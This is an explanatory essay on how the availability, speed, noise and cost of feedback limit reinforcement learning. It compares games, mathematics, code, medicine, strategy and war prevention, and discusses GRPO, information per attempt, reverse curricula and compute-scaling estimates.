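# Where trial-and-error learning is limited by the availability of feedback and simulation

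## What learning by trial and error requires

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Nobody tells it which action was right. It has to find out by trying, and because the score often comes only after a long run of actions, it also has to work out which of them mattered. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), count backgammon, chess, Go, poker and Atari video games among the tasks at which such systems have equalled or beaten people. (David Silver led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo; Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook.)

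Those tasks are unusual because a computer can attempt them millions of times for little more than the price of the electricity and measure the result of each attempt immediately. Neither is possible when treating patients or running a company. How far RL can go therefore depends a good deal on where its feedback comes from and how hard it is to get.

### The learning loop

*RLVE* (2025), a paper on practice tasks for language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), illustrates the method with a small example, sorting a list of numbers. Each of the paper's practice tasks has a question template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and another program that scores the answers without human judgement.

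Suppose the template asks for numbers in ascending order and the generator supplies 7, 2, 9, 4. The model writes out an answer, one number after another. This is one attempt, also called an episode, rollout or trajectory. The model chooses what to write next by a rule called its policy, which here is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. The checker compares the answer with 2, 4, 7, 9 and returns a reward of 1 if the order is right and 0 if it is wrong.

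The last step is to adjust the policy. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, the pass rate is 25 percent and the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer beats the average by 0.75 and each wrong one falls short by 0.25. The training program changes the network's values slightly, making the choices in the two correct answers more probable and the choices in the six wrong ones less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average. Then the generator draws a new list and the loop starts again. Every task in *RLVE* has a difficulty level, and in sorting a higher level means more numbers, so the lists can get longer as the pass rate climbs.

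The learner improves only when its attempts earn different rewards. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the policy does not change. So the learner has to keep trying actions that have not yet been shown to work, which researchers call exploration, and many of them will turn out worse than what it already does. This does no harm in sorting, but in other tasks it is a large part of the difficulty.

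The horizon of a task is the number of decisions between the start of an attempt and its outcome, while the feedback delay is the calendar time between an action and the outcome used to score it. A game of Go may have a long horizon of a couple of hundred moves, but the delay is short because a computer can play a game against itself very quickly, and more computing power makes it quicker still. A doctor who gives a single injection and checks its effect a year later has a horizon of one decision and a delay of twelve months, which more computing power can't shorten.

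### Practice compared with pretraining

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining rather than trial and error. In pretraining, a model reads a huge body of text that people wrote for other reasons and learns to predict each next piece of it. The text already contains the right answers, so the model needs no attempts or scoring scheme, and nobody has to wait for a result.

The drawback is that the model learns what people did and said, but not what its own choices would lead to. RL can go beyond what people have done if something can score the model's new attempts. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a program can check line by line. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using feedback from the checking program, without a mathematician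 having to read any of them.

The two methods now usually work together. Pretraining produces a policy that succeeds at least some of the time, which the loop needs to get started, and RL then raises the pass rate. In a review of the year excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes training on automatically checked rewards as the major new stage that developers added to language model training in 2025. The models practiced largely on mathematics and code puzzles. According to Karpathy, they began to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches without anyone teaching them to.

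Silver and Sutton expect this sort of experience to eventually dwarf human data. But they acknowledge that the earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Several AI researchers have listed what the closed problems had that the open-ended ones lack.

### What AI researchers say a task must offer

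In his Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, listed three conditions that make a problem suit AI: a massive space of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimise, and either a lot of data or an accurate and efficient simulator (a program that computes what an action would lead to). The first condition identifies problems that are too big for simpler methods and has little to do with feedback. The third is more relevant because either data or a simulator can meet it. A problem can therefore suit AI even if a machine cannot practise it, as with AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which Hassabis shared the prize, which learned from structures that laboratories had already determined.

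In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, Karpathy proposes predicting whether a task will be automated by asking how far an AI can practise it. The task must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the system can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt). He argues that in the 1980s the best clue to whether computers would take over a job was whether somebody could write down its rules, and that today it is whether a computer can check the result. For tasks that fail this test, he sees two remaining routes, imitating people or hoping that skill from checkable tasks generalises, and he rates neither highly.

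A few months earlier, in July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, had gone into more detail about the checking. He starts from the observation that checking and solving can differ enormously in effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. With a new diet it is the other way round: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether the diet does a population any good. How easily AI can learn a task, on his account, depends on five properties:

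- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: checking one solution takes seconds;
- scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible;
- graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Sorting has the first four. It lacks the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging many of these results gives a graded score.

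His most useful remark may be that people can change how easy a task is to check. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but once someone has written a good set of test cases, a computer can check any number of programs in seconds. An answer key does the same for competition mathematics. A task that nobody can check easily today may therefore become easy to check if someone puts in the work. The diet has no such shortcut, because the years of waiting are part of the test.

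Wei calls the link between checking and learning a law, and predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. As evidence, he notes that most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This is good evidence about checkable tasks but very little about others, because few of those have become benchmarks. Wei himself acknowledges that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular.

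### Affordable errors and a stable world

Karpathy and Wei write mainly about tasks inside a computer, where two further conditions are so easy to meet that neither lists them.

One requirement is that mistakes do only tolerable harm. Starting again erases a mistake inside a program, but often not outside one. A doctor can try again with the next patient, which fits Karpathy's wording, but the last patient is still harmed. "Reset" is therefore better reserved for returning the environment to an earlier state so that another attempt can begin there, which medicine cannot do.

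Damaging errors limit the number of attempts and also distort what the learner finds out. The psychology paper *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes the "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after one bad result and so never discover whether the option was bad or they were unlucky. For example, a manager who abandons a new process because its immediate effects were poor gets no later evidence that could correct that impression. An RL system whose designers forbid it to try anything risky would also be unable to discover whether the options it avoids are bad.

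The other condition is that the world must stay similar enough for old lessons to hold. Hogarth and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who has correctly learned that a certain test predicts who will do well in a job. Then the local university lowers its admission standards, and its graduates no longer include the strongest candidates. The manager, unaware of the change, keeps relying on a lesson learned from a different pool of applicants. People can learn to anticipate regular changes, such as the seasons, but old lessons can fail when past experience gives no way to predict a change.

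This condition gets harder to meet as the feedback delay grows. If a business decision takes five years to show its results, the lesson is about the market of five years ago. Making more such decisions at the same time would not help, because their results would take just as long.

### The same question about people

Long before these lists appeared, psychologists were asking when experience makes people skilled rather than just confident. In 2001, Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the actions that produced them, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing.

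His standard example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues with his fingers and predicting who would fall ill. His predictions always came true because his unwashed hands were spreading the infection. The case is instructive because his feedback looked so good. He made many attempts, and the outcomes were clear and came soon enough to build a reputation on. Of the properties on Wei's list, his feedback lacked only "low noise", and only if noise includes consistent error as well as random variation.

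In their 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues turn the idea into a comparison between the setting in which a person learns and the setting in which the person applies the lesson. They call an environment kind when the two match, apart from random error, and wicked when they differ systematically. In the hiring example, learning can go wrong in several ways. The manager may see only how people with high test scores perform, because the firm did not hire the others. The firm may give the people it hires excellent mentors, so that they do well whether or not the test predicts performance. Or the manager may judge applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with the job.

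The difference between random and systematic mismatch matters for any method that uses large amounts of data, because a bigger sample averages out random error but not systematic error. If every case comes from the people the firm chose to hire, a million cases will leave the same gap as a hundred. One proposed remedy is to build kind environments on purpose. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch simulated outcomes of a random process one after another, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong.

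Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert judgement fails, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying fire commanders and others whose judgement was remarkably good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), their joint paper, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable relationships between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, which takes prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

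Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. When researchers went through particular cases with them, they found real cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the regularity condition, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be in the price. In many professions, people have real expertise in some tasks but not in others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists nurses, physicians and auditors both among the occupations with real expertise and among those without it. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

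By comparison, the lists by Karpathy and Wei are mostly about the opportunity to learn. Both assume a regular environment, which is reasonable for mathematics and code but less so for politics. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting impossible because, in a study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. This inference is a little hasty, because political forecasters also get very little feedback, and get it late. They may have failed because there is nothing to learn or because nobody has had the chance to learn it.

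The limits of human experts do not apply directly to machines either. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Where cues are weak, a formula can detect regularities that people miss, and it applies them the same way every time. But its accuracy is still limited, and it requires, among other things, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change.

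### Six tasks compared

The table below applies these conditions to six tasks. Its entries are rough judgements based on the nature of each task, not measurements. "Noise" means anything that makes the outcome a poor guide to the quality of the action.

Drug dosing and company strategy both seem poorly suited to trial and error, but for different reasons. Kahneman and Klein class medicine as a fairly regular environment, so trial and error could teach doctors a lot about doses, but it could also harm patients. In strategy, the lessons are doubtful because failed firms disappear from view, which makes success look more common than it is, and because many of the bold decisions that business books celebrate owed more to luck than to judgement.

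Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as activities full of uncertainty in which the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. Their claim is about fighting a war. Someone trying to prevent one gets few attempts, and if peace holds, it may be for reasons unrelated to their efforts.

| Task | Cost per attempt | Feedback delay | Noise | Resets | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
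| Go | Computing time | Very short in self-play | None: the rules decide who won | Exact, to any position | None |
| Competition mathematics | Computing time | Seconds to minutes | Very low, though faulty reasoning can reach the right answer | Exact | None |
| Warehouse robotics | Robot time, wear and supervision | Seconds to minutes | Moderate: objects, lighting and grip vary | Partial: something has to put the goods back | Usually small: damaged goods or equipment, occasionally an injury |
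| Drug dosing | Part of a patient's treatment | Hours to months | High: patients differ, and many get better or worse for other reasons | None for the same patient | Injury or death |
| Company strategy | A large share of a firm's money and staff time | Years | Very high: luck, rivals and the wider economy | None | Possibly the firm |
| Preventing a war | Political commitments that are hard to take back | Years to decades | Extreme: nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | None | Mass death |

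## How much a single attempt can teach

The less a learner learns from each attempt, the more attempts it needs, and the harder it is to make enough of them. Each attempt at the sorting problem produces a single number, 1 or 0. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, puts an upper limit on how much any learner can learn from that number.

### The information in a pass or a fail

In information theory, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides −log2 p bits of information, so less likely events provide more. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. An event with a one-in-eight chance provides three bits, as much as three coin tosses.

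Now let p be the pass rate. A pass provides −log2 p bits and happens in a share p of attempts. A fail provides −log2(1−p) bits and happens in the remaining share, 1−p. Weighting each result by how often it happens gives the average information per attempt:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

At a pass rate of 50 percent, an attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information, the most a pass/fail score can provide. At 1 percent, the average is 0.08 bits. A pass then provides 6.6 bits, but only about one attempt in a hundred passes, and each fail provides little more than a hundredth of a bit because it was expected. At 0.1 percent, the average is 0.011 bits, so the learner needs nearly ninety attempts to get as much information as it would from one attempt at 50 percent.

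The formula is symmetrical, so a system that passes 99.9 percent of the time also gets 0.011 bits per attempt. Removing the last rare errors from a good system is therefore slow too.

H(p) covers only the score. A programmer whose code fails a test also sees an error message and can think about what went wrong. The usual training methods for language models use only the score, and *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that a bare "fail" doesn't show where in the program the mistake is.

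### Learning from a group of attempts

The procedure in the sorting example, which compares several attempts at one problem with their average, is a simplified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The previous standard method needed a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward.

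In the sorting example, an answer counted by its distance from the average. GRPO rescales that distance to get the answer's advantage, where r is its reward:

advantage = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good step in a failed proof becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. Good steps appear more often in successful answers, so training can distinguish them from mistakes, but only over many attempts.

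*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, with a group of 64 answers for each question. The training raised a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

As in the sorting example, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that all K of them fail is (1−p)^K. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, about 94 percent of groups of 64 contain no success, and the computing power used on them is wasted. This share falls quickly as the model improves. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate in *I-SDPO* that, with groups of 16, 18.5 percent fail completely at a pass rate of 10 percent, but only 2.8 percent do at a pass rate of 20 percent.

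Nearly all of the other 6 percent of groups at the 0.1 percent pass rate contain exactly one success. That answer has an advantage of about 7.9, while each of the 63 failures has about −0.13, so the one success weighs as much as all the failures together. Training makes its accidental features, such as an odd choice of words or a lucky guess, more probable along with whatever made it work. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives formally that when successes are rare, the update rests on very few samples, often one, and has a low signal-to-noise ratio. Training at a very low pass rate therefore goes long stretches without an update, and the updates that do occur are large and unreliable.

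Silent groups explain some of the difficulty of learning from hard problems, but not all of it. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. But a weaker model would fail more problems whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation doesn't show how much silent groups matter. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) provides more direct evidence by counting, for groups of eight, the training steps on which each problem contributed an update. Hard problems on which the model improved slowly contributed on 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy ones. Yet more than a fifth of these hard problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them.

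*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one system that replaces uniform groups with new ones and another that predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them. Both save computing power, but neither helps with a problem that the model never solves. For those problems, Zhang and colleagues use a method that requires a known solution. When a whole group fails, the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution. On a set of science questions, this raised average accuracy to 70.3 percent, from 56.7 percent with GRPO alone.

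### The combination lock

A standard example among theorists of a task that is nearly impossible to learn from its final score is a lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. The learner gets a reward only if the lock opens, and it sees no sign of progress along the way. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the example back to Koenig and Simmons.

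There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible sequences, so a learner that guesses at random needs about a million attempts on average. Keeping a list of failed sequences would halve that number. Each additional choice doubles the number of attempts, so a lock with 30 choices would take about a billion. The learner also doesn't get gradually closer to the right sequence. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* considers a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action and starts with every estimate at zero. In this kind of lock, all the estimates stay at zero until the first complete success.

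Now suppose that someone can set the lock so that the first 19 choices are already right. The learner tries left and right, and one of them opens the lock. Next, the person sets the lock so that only the first 18 choices are right. The learner again tries left and right, following each with the final choice it now knows. Working backwards takes at most two attempts for each of the 20 choices, or 40 in total.

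The information formula accounts for the difference. Identifying one sequence among 2^20 takes 20 bits. A blind attempt passes about once in a million times and provides about 0.00002 bits, while an attempt from the right starting point passes half the time and provides a full bit. (In principle 20 attempts would do, because if left fails, the answer must be right. The figure of 40 is for a learner that has to see each success for itself.)

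The backward method needs more than resets. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which applied it to robot tasks, also assumes that the designer knows a state in which the goal has been achieved and that the robot can get from there to the starting states and back. A robot can pull a key out of a lock and put it back in, but the method wouldn't work for breaking an egg, because the robot can't reverse the break.

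Returning to an intermediate state is unusually easy with language models, because the state of a half-finished proof is just the text so far. Starting near the goal means giving the model most of a solution and asking for the rest. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) started near the end of a worked solution and moved the starting point back, typically in five or six stages. *POPE* (2026) gives the model a short opening from a human-written solution to each hard problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the openings of earlier correct attempts, and finds that what the model learns this way carries over to the same problems without the openings.

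Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, applied the idea to tasks with many separate actions. Their model first practises from near the end of a successful run, then from progressively earlier points, and finally on situations it gets into by itself. A small model trained this way completed 90.1 percent of tasks in a simulated household and 80.2 percent in a simulated online shop, compared with 72.8 and 56.8 percent for GRPO. Not all of the gain comes from the starting points, because the method also divides credit for a success differently between early and late actions. The GRPO figures also come from an earlier paper. The method needs a successful run of every training task to begin with.

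When nobody has a solution to a task, a designer may still be able to make easier versions of it. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper about finding the shapes of molecules, analyses a learner that practises on a lock with one choice, then two, then three. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of choices, which is far slower than doubling with each added choice. But someone has to build the shorter locks, and each has to give its own reward. Some tasks, such as running a company for ten years, have no obvious short version.

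### Noise and delay

The right sequence always opens a combination lock, but in most tasks outside a computer, good actions sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed, so one result is weak evidence of an action's quality. More attempts solve this, as long as the errors are random. Suppose 50 percent of visitors sign up on one version of a web page and 51 percent on another. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, and each page needs about 20,000 visitors before the difference is twice the typical error. These visitors can come one after another or all at once, so a large website could have its answer in an hour.

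Feedback delay does not shrink in this way, because each round of RL uses the policy produced by the previous round and can't begin until that round's results are in. The number of rounds is often modest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, follows a model's progress in mathematics and coding over 350 updates. Waiting ten seconds for the results of each round would add about an hour in total, and waiting a day would add nearly a year. With a delay of one year, even 100 successive updates would take a century, regardless of how many attempts ran in parallel.

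Delay also changes which methods are worth using. Suppose the combination lock takes a year to show whether it has opened. A million people trying different sequences at the same time would finish in one year. The backward method needs only 40 attempts, but its 20 rounds would take 20 years. Working back five choices at a time is a compromise that would take four years and 128 attempts. Methods that need fewer attempts generally use each round's results to choose what to try next, so they have to wait through the delay in every round. A task whose attempts are both costly and slow to give results rules out both a million simultaneous attempts and 20 successive rounds.

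Learning does not always have to take a century. One round can be enough to find out which of ten known options works best. A learner can also start a new batch of attempts every month without waiting for the last one to finish, although each update then uses results from a policy that is a year out of date. Or it can learn from an early sign of the outcome, but how well this works depends on how well the sign predicts the outcome.

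### The comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares trial and error with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to RL has cut the information available to a model per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

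Identifying the next token of a text from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token in pretraining. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of this information, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of the training period.

In RL, the model may have to write a long chain of reasoning before it gets a score. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens for a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000. One bit for more than 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at the longest software tasks models could then do takes a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Processing a token takes roughly the same computation in both kinds of training,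 so they differ in bits per unit of computation by about the same ratio as in bits per token.

This assumes a pass rate of 50 percent, the best case for RL. At lower pass rates, RL compares even less favorably. Being shown the right answer teaches a model −log2 p bits, where p is the chance that the model would have given that answer itself, so a worse model learns more. But a bad model learns almost nothing from a pass/fail score. The table assumes a question with a single right answer.

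| Pass rate | Bits from a pass/fail score | Bits from being shown the answer | Chance that 64 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 94% |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 99.9% |

The bottom row roughly represents an untrained model that has to guess one token out of 100,000. Its pass rate has to grow a thousandfold, to about 1 percent, before an attempt yields even 0.08 bits. Until then, its occasional successes produce the unreliable jumps described above. Above a pass rate of 50 percent, a score provides more information than the answer does. At 90 percent, the score provides 0.47 bits and the answer only 0.15. Even then, the length of the attempts puts RL at a disadvantage. This is why developers like to keep the pass rate near the middle of the range, by making problems harder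 as the model improves or, in games, by having it play against an opponent of its own strength.

### Few bits about the right thing

RL often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, which pretraining on a similar number of examples would not do. This is puzzling if RL gets so little information from each attempt.

The best answer is that predicting text and receiving a pass/fail score provide information about different things. Most of what a model learns from predicting a text has nothing to do with solving any particular problem. To predict a worked solution word for word, it has to learn that the author prefers "hence" to "so", and nothing in the training indicates that this matters less than the algebra. A pass/fail score contains much less information, but all of it concerns whether the attempt succeeded, which is what the developer cares about.

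Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. When a model answers the same question many times, they argue, whatever helps it succeed is consistently associated with reward, while everything else varies at random and cancels out. If so, little information should remain to be learned. To test this, they took a language model with more than seven billion adjustable values and let training change only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 76 to 91 percent, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83 percent.

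The headline figure probably overstates the method's benefit. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88 percent on GSM8K, so part of the rise may reflect how the researchers ran the test. But they also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics questions. Training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training all seven billion raised it to 55.2 percent, so the 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the full improvement.

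So little information can make such a difference presumably because the model could nearly do the problems already. Morris and colleagues note that the family of models that responded best may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds in its experiments that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the better it performs after RL, and that this relationship strengthens with more RL. On this view, pretraining supplies nearly all of the bits, and RL adds the few needed to make an unreliable ability reliable.

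Ord's arithmetic still holds despite this reply. A model with random values could not learn English from pass/fail scores, because it would write gibberish and every attempt would fail. Ord also concedes much of the reply in advance. He says that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, that scores for partial success might provide more than one bit, and that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that, because of the shortage of information, RL will make models very good at the tasks they practise but improve them less at other tasks than pretraining used to.

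The two positions differ on how far a pretrained model has to move to learn a new task. The shortage of bits hardly matters if the model already succeeds in one attempt out of ten, but if it never succeeds, it gets no bits and their quality is irrelevant. Pretraining has evidently brought models close enough for mathematics and code. There is less reason to expect this for a task that people have rarely written about, or have written about without recording what worked.

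Learning even a little can take many attempts. The GSM8K experiment involved three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. That is a small job on a computer, but a clinical trial with one patient per attempt would be enormous.

### What more computing power buys

Even if feedback is free and instant, a developer can run out of computing power. A developer can improve a reasoning model by using more computing power for RL during training, or for inference, by letting the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning each time someone uses it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimated that RL computing power has to grow 10,000-fold to achieve the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference.

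He got this from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the model's score on AIME problems rising as computing power increases about 100-fold. The score climbs from roughly 20 to 80 percent with more inference, but only about half as far, from about 33 to 66 percent, with more RL. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000-fold in total. The training curve for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits the estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

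Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining, and older estimates suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference. In a bolder extrapolation, Ord uses his rule to estimate that it would take a million times more RL. Developers could afford the early increases because RL began as a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL after GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out.

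The research organisation Epoch AI replied in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks that a model can already do to some extent, and that much of the benefit of RL comes from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. But it considers the data too thin for a number like 10,000. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. (Ord does reproduce a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which supports his reading of the 100-fold range, but the absolute amounts are still missing.)

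Epoch AI's more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. It cites one comparison in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on similar tests. If a doubled slope also held for OpenAI's models, 100 times more RL compute would help as much as 100 times more inference compute, and the gap that Ord found would disappear. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so this is only a possibility. It also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was still a small part of the cost.

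The shape of the curve is another reason for caution. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that as computing power multiplies, the pass rate rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. Ord assumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of such an S-shaped curve. If so, his rule describes the steep part, and a model near the ceiling would gain even less from more RL until someone improved the method or gave it new tasks.

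The shortage of bits does not by itself explain the shallow slope, though Ord says that the two fit together. If RL needed 10,000 times more computing power than pretraining for every gain, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply, because each further 100-fold increase would still bring the same improvement. The slope gets shallower only if attempts become less informative per unit of computing power as training goes on. This would happen if attempts got longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number already made, 100 times more computing power allows only about ten times more attempts, each still providing at most one bit.

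## Tasks a computer can check: games, mathematics and code

RL has gone furthest in games, mathematics and code, where a program can score an attempt quickly and with little computation. Some of these programs help a learner much more than others. A program with the rules of chess can determine who has won and compute the position that follows any move, while a program with an answer key can only check whether the final answer is right.

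### Self-play in a game with exact rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. Search: before each move, the program tries out lines of play in memory, using the rules to compute each new position and the network to judge it. In training it did this 800 times per move.
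2. Play: the program makes one of the moves that the search favoured, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. Score: the rules determine whether the game was a win, a loss or a draw.
4. Update: training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its move probabilities come closer to those the search arrived at.

Improving the network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. According to the 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues in *Science*, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after about four hours.

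This design mostly avoids the problem that pass/fail scores carry little information. The result of a game provides little more than one bit, but the search also produces an improved set of move probabilities for every position. A game of 80 moves therefore gives the program 80 sets of probabilities to learn from, as well as the result. Because the program plays against itself, its opponent is always at the right level. Few tasks outside games offer either advantage, because the search requires exact rules and a matched opponent requires a competitive task.

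### Proof search with a formal checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. These rules are as exact as those of chess, so a system can search through possible proofs much as AlphaZero searches through moves. Lean displays what remains to be proved, the system proposes a step, and Lean either rejects the step or updates what remains. When nothing remains, the proof is complete, and training makes the system more likely to propose the steps that led there.

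But mathematics has no opponent who gets stronger along with the learner, so somebody has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. Mathematicians have stated far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated informal problems into 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). The hundred million proofs that Silver and Sutton mention were AlphaProof's answers to these exercises. A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because the system can still try to prove or disprove it.

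*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes an additional stage for the hardest problems, in which AlphaProof generates many variants of a problem and trains on them before returning to the original. With the help of AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) equates with a silver medal. The comparison is slightly generous, because people translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total.

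A Lean check removes the need to trust the system that wrote the proof, but it will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

### Language models with answer keys and test suites

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned from a much cruder check. Its developers used GRPO to train a pretrained language model on mathematics and programming problems, letting it reason at any length. A program compared its final answer with an answer key or ran its code against tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that the reward also depended on formatting and on whether the model kept to one language.

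DeepSeek reports that it trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with RL directly after pretraining, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. During RL, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its answers grew longer, presumably because longer reasoning succeeded more often.

Unlike Lean, an answer key does not check the reasoning, so a model can earn full marks for a lucky guess or a faulty argument. But the method works in ordinary language, on any question with a known answer. Patel and AJ report that one stage of training for Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used fewer than 4,000 questions, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as it could handle. Finding such questions means running the model many times on a larger collection and discarding most of it. A later stage covered more than 20 subject areas, and Alibaba did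 not disclose how many questions it used.

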